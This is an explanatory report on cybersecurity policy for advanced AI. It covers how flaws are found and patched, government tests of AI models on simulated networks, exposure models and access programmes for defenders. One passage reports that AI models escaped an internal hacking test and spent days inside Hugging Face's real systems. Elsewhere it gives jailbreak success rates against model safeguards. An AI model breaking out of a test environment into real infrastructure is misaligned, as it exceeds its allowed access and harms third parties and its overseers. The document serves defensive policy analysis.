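# Preparing cybersecurity policy for advanced AI: what governments and institutions can do before attack capabilities mature

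## How software flaws are found, fixed and exploited, and what AI has changed

Cybersecurity policy for advanced AI consists of the laws, agreements and working arrangements that governments, software makers and AI developers use to try to stop attackers from using AI models to attack the computer systems societies depend on. Most of it concerns vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are faults in software or hardware that let someone do what the system should not allow, such as read another customer's records or take over a machine remotely. People have found, fixed and exploited these flaws for decades, and the institutions that handle them developed around the speed of skilled human work. In 2026 AI models became able to do much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws, but fixing them still depends mostly on people.

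### One flaw from beginning to end

Suppose hospitals use a program to share medical scans over the internet. One of its programmers writes a routine that reads a file name from a visitor's request and sends back the file, but forgets to check that the file is in the scans folder. A visitor who types the right characters can now fetch any file on the machine, including the stored passwords. The program still does everything its users want, so the flaw may go unnoticed for years. The faulty routine may also have been written outside the company, because commercial products contain a great deal of open-source code, which anyone may copy and reuse. The person or team responsible for an open-source project, often unpaid, is called its maintainer, and a flaw in the project's code is also in every product that has copied it.

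The person who finds a flaw may work for the software's maker or may be an outside researcher who searches other companies' software, often for a "bug bounty", a payment for each valid report. Outsiders do a large share of this work. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, counted about 7,200 people and teams outside the software companies who received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. Intelligence agencies and criminals also search for flaws, but have reasons to keep quiet about what they find.

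A well-meaning finder normally follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately and publishing only after a fix or an agreed deadline. Until then, everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret, a period called the embargo. During the embargo, the maker reproduces the fault, judges how serious it is and writes a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability. The patch for the hospital program might be only two lines of code, but testing that they do not stop a radiologist from opening a scan can take far longer than writing them.

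When the flaw becomes public, it receives a number in CVE, the common international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The entry records the date, the makers affected, the kind of weakness and its severity, so that a hospital, its supplier and a government agency know they are discussing the same fault. Makers can publish entries for their own products, and a researcher can go through an independent issuer if a maker will not cooperate.

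A patch protects a system only once the operator, the organisation that runs the software, installs it. The operator may first have to test the patch, wait for a quiet night and take equipment out of service. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed and work back to an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public, according to earlier research that Mosk cites. The time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's public disclosure (or its patch) and its first known use in an attack, has shrunk so much that it is often negative, meaning that attackers used the flaw before it was disclosed or patched.

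A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the maker has released a fix, so even an alert operator has no patch to install. Once someone notices a zero-day attack, half of the patches arrive within 9 days, but the average wait is 34 days because a minority of cases take much longer. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws known to have been used in attacks, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Few flaws end up on such lists. Of those that 13 large US firms disclosed before April 2026, attackers used about 1.4% within a month, according to Mosk's figures. An operator facing hundreds of patches therefore has to guess which few are urgent.

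### How far AI attack capability has come

At the start of 2026, the evidence on AI and hacking was suggestive but limited. The February edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded AI companies' findings that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. It also reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person up to about half an hour.

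Two months later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its results for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic, the model's developer, had kept it from general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. AISI tested the model on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the contestant must break into a program and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, against 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated company was small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and an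 attack route that AISI had planted for the model to find.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of the same model soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had passed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the original Mythos score on The Last Ones, so a second company had a model of roughly that strength.

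On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected frontier AI models, the most capable ones, to exceed what industry was preparing for and to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months", they wrote. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*, the agencies also warned that AI was lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

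Test results have matched the forecast. The security firm Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with a suite called FrontierCyber. In its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, compared with 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on Medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Both models did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels only roughly indicate difficulty. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

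The largest step came on 1 December 2026, when AISI published results from a much harder range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has three separate sections for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system for deciding who may log in to what. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, signatures or encryption protect internal traffic, and automatic protection software runs on the machines. AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design.

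The models started from a machine with a network connection and no login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research section's chief administrator account, which is enough to control the section's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on any earlier range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's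 hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

AISI disclosed several ways the range differed from a working company. No security team watched or responded. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. A router fault also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they did not have to break into the outward-facing ones, where a missing patch does the most harm. Zero Energy is strong evidence about what a model can do once it can reach a company's internal systems, but weaker evidence about getting in from the internet. AISI also thought that models could do better with better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance.

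The NCSC published its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It also cautioned, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), that the results "should not be read as proof" that every well-defended organisation was now open to attack. It told organisations that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and asked them to take whatever they could off the internet and patch the rest within hours instead of days.

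### What "before capabilities mature" can still mean

Zero Energy is good evidence that strong attack capability already exists. It has not yet spread to everyone who would misuse it, which leaves governments some time to prepare, though not much.

AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, but the public version refuses many harmful requests. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the company's own set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model past its rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards are a real obstacle, but about one in twelve of these prompts still succeeds, and an attacker can try again.

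Open-weight models have no such protection, because anyone can download their parameters and run them without the developer's supervision. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the frontier by months. AISI put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June, according to a review of the first months after Mythos Preview by Aspen Digital, a US policy programme. The NCSC expects open models to reach cyber abilities comparable to those of the newest models during 2027. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly judge in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that controlling access to strong models may gain time but is unlikely to last.

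Real networks also differ from test ranges in ways that can make attacks harder or easier. Real companies may have people watching for intruders, and the NCSC thinks that attacks of the Zero Energy kind would probably be detectable. But most companies also have forgotten servers, old software that nobody dares to switch off, and staff who reuse passwords, all of which the range left out. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its live systems, and OpenAI then revealed that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from an internal hacking test and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as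 exposed login details.

Criminals have been slower to use AI than the test results might suggest. By late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and exploited no new weaknesses. There are exceptions. In May Google caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed had been developed with the help of AI, and in July the security company Sysdig described ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent, which rewrote its own failing exploit in 31 seconds. Still, most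 of the present danger comes from modest models and old flaws, and attackers have for some time been able to break into organisations that neglect their patches.

NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. According to the National Academies, attackers should gain first because they need only one way in, while defenders have to cover them all. AI can also reduce the steps and time needed for reconnaissance and finding flaws, but installing a patch means coordinating teams and taking care not to break the service. The Academies think AI could favour defenders in the long run, given sustained investment. Aspen Digital points out that defenders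 already have some advantages, including lawful access to their own systems and far more people, but someone has to put these to use.

### Where policy can act

Policy can start to help before a flaw exists, by giving makers reasons to write safer software. Some weaknesses, however, lie in the encryption that many programs rely on. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 US agencies said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. Fixing such weaknesses means replacing the encryption, which takes years of preparation.

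Once a flaw exists, attackers and defenders compete to find it first. Early access for defenders, also called differential or trusted access, gives vetted defenders a strong model before its general release so that they can search their own code first. Disclosure rules then govern whom the finder tells and how long the embargo lasts, and Chinese and EU law also requires makers to report certain flaws to the authorities. If vulnerability reports arrive faster than anyone can read them, a clearinghouse can help by collecting them, removing duplicates, checking and ranking them, and passing them to those who must act. President Trump ordered one for the United States in Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and the administration announced it in July as Gold Eagle. Someone must still write the patch, and for open-source code that is often the unpaid maintainer.

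Once a patch is available, organizations still have to install it. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets the order in which US civilian agencies should deal with flaws, based on whether the system is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. A small hospital or water company may have nobody to do this work, even with clear priorities, so other measures provide tools, staff or services from outside. When an attack does happen, AI developers and defenders who have arrangements to share information can warn the next target before the attacker reaches it.

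## The race between repair and attack, in numbers

Some of these measures slow attackers down, some speed up repairs, and others leave attackers fewer flaws to find. A convenient way to compare them is by the average number of days a system is open to attack through a given flaw.

### Days of exposure

Suppose that a maker releases a patch on day 0 and that the share of systems without it halves every h days. After t days that share is exp(−kt), where k = ln 2/h and ln 2 is about 0.69. Attackers begin to use the flaw on day T. Adding up the unpatched share over all the days from T onwards gives

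exposure per system = exp(−kT)/k days.

This is an average over all systems. A system patched before day T has no exposure, while a neglected one may be exposed for hundreds of days.

If the unpatched share halves every 30 days and attacks begin on day 30, the average system is exposed for about 22 days. If attacks begin on day 1, that rises to about 42 days. Operators could bring it back to about 21 days by patching twice as fast, halving the unpatched share every 15 days.

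Once attackers are this fast, they gain little by getting faster. With h at 30 days, exposure is about 43 days even if attacks begin at the moment of release, so cutting the time to exploit from a day to a minute adds only one day. Delaying attackers by one more day reduces each system's exposure by at most one day, whereas halving h reduces it by about 21.

Attacks may also begin before the patch is released, which makes T negative. Every system is then exposed until the patch appears, so the exposure is the number of days from the first attack to the patch, plus 1/k. If attacks begin a week before the patch, the exposure is 7 + 43, or about 50 days. Operators can shorten the 43 days by installing the patch faster, but only a quicker fix from the maker, or some defence other than the patch, can shorten the 7 days.

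The formula assumes that the patch fully works and that every operator eventually installs it. If 5% of systems never get the patch, exposure over the first year in the one-day example is about 58 days instead of 42. The formula also assumes that attacks start at full strength on day T and stay at that level. In practice, intrusions are fairly rare while only a description of the flaw is circulating and jump once attack tools appear, according to research cited in Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

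The formula also treats every unpatched system as equally at risk. It counts a hospital's patient database the same as a forgotten test server, although attackers prefer valuable targets and the owners of those targets tend to patch sooner. Halving the exposure therefore may not halve the break-ins or the damage. And the formula applies only to flaws that attackers use. In Mosk's count, they used about 1.4% of flaws within a month.

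### How fast attackers move

A paper by Google puts the time to exploit at 1.3 years in 2020 and 1.6 days in 2026, and links to the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created. According to the notes on method at the end of Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, the site counts the days from the publication of a flaw's CVE entry to the first confirmed attack. It includes only flaws with a confirmed attack, which number about 3,500, or 1.5% of those published since 2018. It groups them by the year in their CVE number, drops the highest and lowest 5% of values and averages the rest.

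This method makes recent years look faster than they are. By December 2026, attackers have had at most eleven months to start using a flaw published in 2026, but about six years to start using one from 2020. Even if attackers behaved the same way every year, the newest group would show the shortest average, and the site warns of this bias. The early figures are distorted for a different reason. CISA's KEV catalogue began only in November 2021, so a 2018 flaw that attackers used within a week could not enter it until about three years later. For many older flaws the site uses the date on which exploit code appeared, which may be well before or after the first attack.

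The average for 2026 also keeps changing. Tom's Hardware reported just over a day, and a reference page called *Zero Day Clock* gives nine hours. By the time StackHawk, a security company, wrote about the site, the average had turned negative. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, lists a median of 84 days for 2021, when the average was close to a year, and 6 days for 2023. The times are clearly getting shorter, but "1.6 days" is one reading of a number that will change as attackers exploit more of this year's flaws.

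The other widely used figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations from 2025, estimates the mean time to exploit at −7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. The same measure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

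Mandiant counts the time to exploitation from the patch's release, while the Zero Day Clock counts it from the CVE's publication, and the two dates can be far apart. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on 1 March, attackers exploit the flaw on 8 March and the CVE entry appears on 10 March. Attackers took seven days counting from the patch, but they struck two days before the CVE entry, so by that measure the flaw looks like a zero-day even though every operator had a week to install the fix. The patch date matches T in the formula.

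Mandiant's figure has its own bias, because investigators see only the flaws used in intrusions that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to investigate. A flaw that spies quietly use for months before a patch can also shift the average a lot. If attackers first use nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though operators had a patch before the attack in nine of the ten cases. Kutscher does say that exploitation now "routinely" precedes the patch, but the average alone cannot show this. Attackers used exploits to get in in only 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so the exposure formula doesn't apply to most of them.

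In the American debate over Gold Eagle, Cybersecurity Dive cited the seven days alongside a call from Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, for much faster patch management. Installing patches faster would shorten the exposure after a patch is released, but these seven days fall before a patch is available.

Other companies count differently. VulnCheck, which supplies most of the Zero Day Clock's dates, found 884 flaws whose first known exploitation came in 2025. Attackers exploited almost 30% of them on or before the day of CVE publication, up from 24% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. The Zero Day Clock's share for 2026 is 68%, but the two figures cover different years and different groups of flaws. VulnCheck's total includes old flaws first exploited in 2025, whereas the clock's 2026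 group contains only new ones. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5. CISA lists a flaw only after confirming an attack, so part of the fall may come from quicker work at CISA.

By all these measures, attackers are getting faster, and most of the change came before AI could have caused it. Mandiant's series had already fallen below zero in 2024, and Kutscher does not consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI.

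An average time to attack is the wrong input for the exposure formula. Take two flaws, one attacked after 1 day and one after 125. Their average is 63 days, and with h at 30, a flaw attacked on day 63 gives about 10 days of exposure. Calculated separately, the two flaws give 42 and 2 days, an average of 22. Averaging the times first understates exposure because most of it comes from the quick attacks. A spread of times is more useful. StackHawk quotes Google's threat analysts as finding that, of the flaws attackers took up after disclosure, they used 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. With h at 30, these figures give an average of 17 to 32 days of exposure per flaw, depending on when the attacks came within each interval.

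### Does fixing flaws leave attackers fewer?

Total exposure also depends on how many flaws attackers have to work with. Defenders who search for flaws hope to reach them first, but in 2004 Rescorla questioned whether this worked. If a finder publishes a flaw, attackers learn of it, and society bears the cost of the attacks that follow, C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case society bears the cost of a period of secret attacks, C_priv, and then C_pub as well once the flaw comes to light. With p as the probability that an attacker finds it, publishing is better only if

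p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 80%.

Rescorla estimated p from how quickly flaws run out. If searching depletes the pool, discoveries in any one release of a program should decline over the years, but Rescorla found no statistically significant decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Pooling 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerates depletion gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, which means all searchers together would find about 24% of the remaining flaws in a year. The data were also consistent with no depletion at all, in which case p is close to zero and publishing mostly helps attackers. Rescorla also argued that society should prefer to delay the harm even if someone would eventually find every flaw.

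Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tested the claim in *Milk or Wine* on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. Rescorla had relied on a public database that often omitted the older versions a flaw affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. Ozment and Schechter went through the source code by hand to find when each flaw had entered it. Over 7.5 years, reports of flaws present from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Only one of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably, and it estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the original flaws.

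The fall was slow, however. Of the original flaws that were found, half took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may have come from searchers losing interest. A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, supports their result. They covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the Firefox browser, and found fewer remaining flaws in both over time. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. The better evidence therefore suggests that searching depletes the flaws in existing code, while new code adds more.

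Depletion helps only if defenders remove the flaws that attackers would have found. Rescorla assumed that searchers find flaws in random order. Simon (2004) objected in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that in practice the flaws one person finds are the ones others are likely to find. Rescorla, whom Simon quotes, replied by asking why, in that case, obvious errors survive for so long in popular code.

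Researchers later measured the overlap, and their results differ. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined records of more than 200 exploits for flaws that software makers had not fixed. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These are corrected figures. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that the first version had mistakenly counted some automatically generated duplicates and repeat reports from the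 same person.

Much of the gap comes from the kinds of flaws in each sample. RAND's exploits came from a single private research group, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, and a skilled group that wants its exploits to last has reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to makers, in products that many researchers search, often for a bounty. The two studies also count different events. RAND's rate is for one year and includes only flaws that an outsider disclosed publicly. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to the maker, and for Chrome and Android more than 60% of these arrived within a month. People have little reason to report a flaw again after it is patched, so a slower patch might have produced more duplicates. Neither study could count discoveries that attackers kept secret, so both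 probably miss some of the overlap that matters most for defence.

### When both sides search with the same AI models

The benefit of repairs depends on how much the flaws defenders fix overlap with those attackers find. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 undiscovered flaws, defenders find and fix 200, and attackers then find 100. If the searches are independent, each flaw the attackers find has a 20% chance of having been fixed already. On average, 20 of the attackers' 100 flaws would already be fixed and 80 would be unpatched.

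Now suppose both sides use similar AI models, which are good at finding the same 250 flaws and poor at finding the other 750. If 90% of each side's finds come from the 250, defenders fix 180 of these, or 72%, and 90 of the attackers' 100 finds fall in the same group. So defenders have already fixed about 65 of the 100 flaws that attackers find, with the same amount of work as before.

The advantage shrinks if attackers have a better model. If theirs is good at finding 500 flaws, including the original 250, the defenders' fixes cover only about 37% of this larger group, and the number of pre-empted finds falls to about 34. A search with last year's model therefore offers much less protection against attackers using this year's. An attacker may also need only one flaw. If an attacker found five, defenders would have pre-empted all five about once in 3,000 cases if the searches were independent,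 and about once in nine if both sides used similar models.

Little evidence exists yet on how often different AI models find the same flaws. In one case, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified code patterns that matched four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. That is far above the rates from 2017, but it is only one program. A high overlap would also make it riskier to keep flaws secret, because attackers would be more likely to know already about an unfixed flaw that a defender's model has found.

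The same example expresses Rescorla's trade-off in days of exposure. With h at 30, each pre-empted find spares every system about 50 days, if attackers would otherwise have used the flaw a week before its patch. With independent searches, the 20 pre-empted finds save about 1,000 days. But the 200 patches also reveal the flaws they fix, and each flaw that attackers start using on day 1 adds 42 days. At Mosk's rate of 1.4%, this adds about 118 days in total, so fixing is clearly worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if attackers use more than about 12% of the published flaws, or about 39% when both sides search with similar models.

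AI could push the rate that high by making exploits easier to write. Caleb Sima, a signatory of the Zero Day Clock, gives a figure of 60% but no evidence for it. The remedy is to install patches faster. If the unpatched share halved every day, fixing the 200 flaws would reduce total exposure even if searches were independent and attackers used every published flaw. Rescorla likewise noted that faster patching would strengthen the case for disclosure, while faster development of attack tools would weaken it.

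### Which term each policy changes

Total exposure is the number of flaws attackers use multiplied by the days of exposure for each. Those days are any time before the patch is released, when every system is vulnerable, plus the time after it, which depends on T, h and the share of systems that never receive the patch.

| Policy | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Safer programming | The number of flaws in the pool |
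| Early access for defenders | The number of unfixed flaws left for attackers to find |
| Limits on who can use strong AI models | The number of flaws attackers find, and T |
| Embargoes and disclosure deadlines | T, and the time a maker has before attackers learn of the flaw |
| Compulsory reporting to governments | The days before the patch: fewer if officials speed up the fix, more if the secret leaks |
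| Clearinghouses and help for maintainers | The days before the patch |
| Sharing information about attacks | The days before the patch, and the risk on each exposed day |
| Automatic updates and patching priorities | h |
| Outside help for weakly defended organisations | h, and the share of systems that never receive the patch |

A policy can improve one term and worsen another. Early access may lead defenders to fix far more flaws, but operators then have far more patches to install. If the extra work means the unpatched share halves every 45 days instead of every 30, the exposure from a flaw that attackers use on day 1 rises from 42 days to 64.

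## Giving defenders access to strong models first

Giving defenders early access is meant to reduce the number of unfixed flaws before attackers can search for them with an equally good model. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran early-access programmes in 2026, but they initially differed on how many people to let in.

### From measurement to repair

The developer first measures what the model can do, because a model may learn to hack without being trained to. Mosk notes that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It found another in FFmpeg, a video program built into many other products, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million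 times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

Anthropic then withheld the model from general release and chose who could use it. A developer has to vet these users carefully, since a dishonest employee or a stolen account would give an attacker access to the model.

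An approved security team gives the model a program and a short instruction. According to Mosk, the model searches the code for likely weak points, tests them, and returns its findings with a working exploit. The exploit shows the team that the flaw is real, but people still have to fix it.

### Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve launch partners, including itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

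A week later OpenAI took a more open approach. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that the company planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification checks. The models refuse verified users less often than the public. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of defenders, also prepared the live attack and proved it on a test service. That version was not much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had trained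 it mainly to refuse less.

Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the public (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and started a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

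Since October Anthropic has sorted defenders into three tiers, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing members move into the top one.

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
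| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their security work and accept basic account security rules. Red Team applicants must also show evidence of competence, such as a recent CVE credit or staff with recognised certificates, and run background checks. Anthropic generally keeps records of members' use of the model to look for misuse. By 30 November, verified US public-sector teams could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

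OpenAI meanwhile became more selective about who could use its strongest models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August the company added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its security project, along with a restricted model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's own scale of cyber ability. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI released it to some organisations first, limited it to defensive uses and planned to open its advanced functions in stages. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the next model as more capable of finding and fixing flaws, as well as more willing to do so. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that only a small number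 of approved customers received it at first.

Both companies have therefore ended up offering a moderately restricted model to many people and their least restricted model to only a few.

### The government's place in the queue

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that under Section 3, which deals with access to strong models, agencies must set up a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other national security officials, decides which models exceed that threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

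Under President Trump's executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity, developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials must protect the developer's secrets and guard against insider threats, under terms quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Participation is voluntary, and section 3 of the order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance.

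An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. The cut matters because the government gets access before everyone else. If attackers will have a comparable model in five months, a 90-day government window would have used up more than half of the time that software makers would otherwise have for repairs. A 30-day window uses up a fifth, unless the developer would have spent those 30 days on its own tests anyway.

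Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. Because the measurements are classified, outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies. Anthropic and the US government currently review every application for Specialized Access together, a practice similar to the joint choice of partners.

The voluntary framework does not exempt developers from other government powers. Ten days after the signing, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. It had received an export control directive to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 was back in use by late August.

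In October senators called for mandatory testing, which would cover developers who don't volunteer for it. Testing would not determine who gets access to a model that passes, and US law has little power over open-weight developers abroad.

### What changed at the firms with access

Glasswing gave some firms access to a model that Anthropic barred others from using, which made it possible to measure the effect of access. Mosk compared 13 US firms with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The US firms were the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. None of the Chinese firms could join because Anthropic's terms have barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

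Counting flaws at the US firms before and after the launch would mix the effect of Mythos with everything else that changed in 2026. Mosk instead used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If disclosures rose fourfold in the first group and twofold in the second, the method credits access with the remaining doubling. The equation is

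log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × Access_it + ε_it

N_it is the number of flaws in firm i's products that became public in month t. The term α_i is the firm's usual level, δ_t is whatever changed for all firms that month, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. Access_it is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 before. Mosk estimated β, the effect of access, at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures more than doubled, with about 36 more per firm each month than the earlier 29.

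Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. AI is especially good at finding memory errors, which it can confirm by making the program crash, but disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much. The firms also don't seem to have been clearing out old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22.

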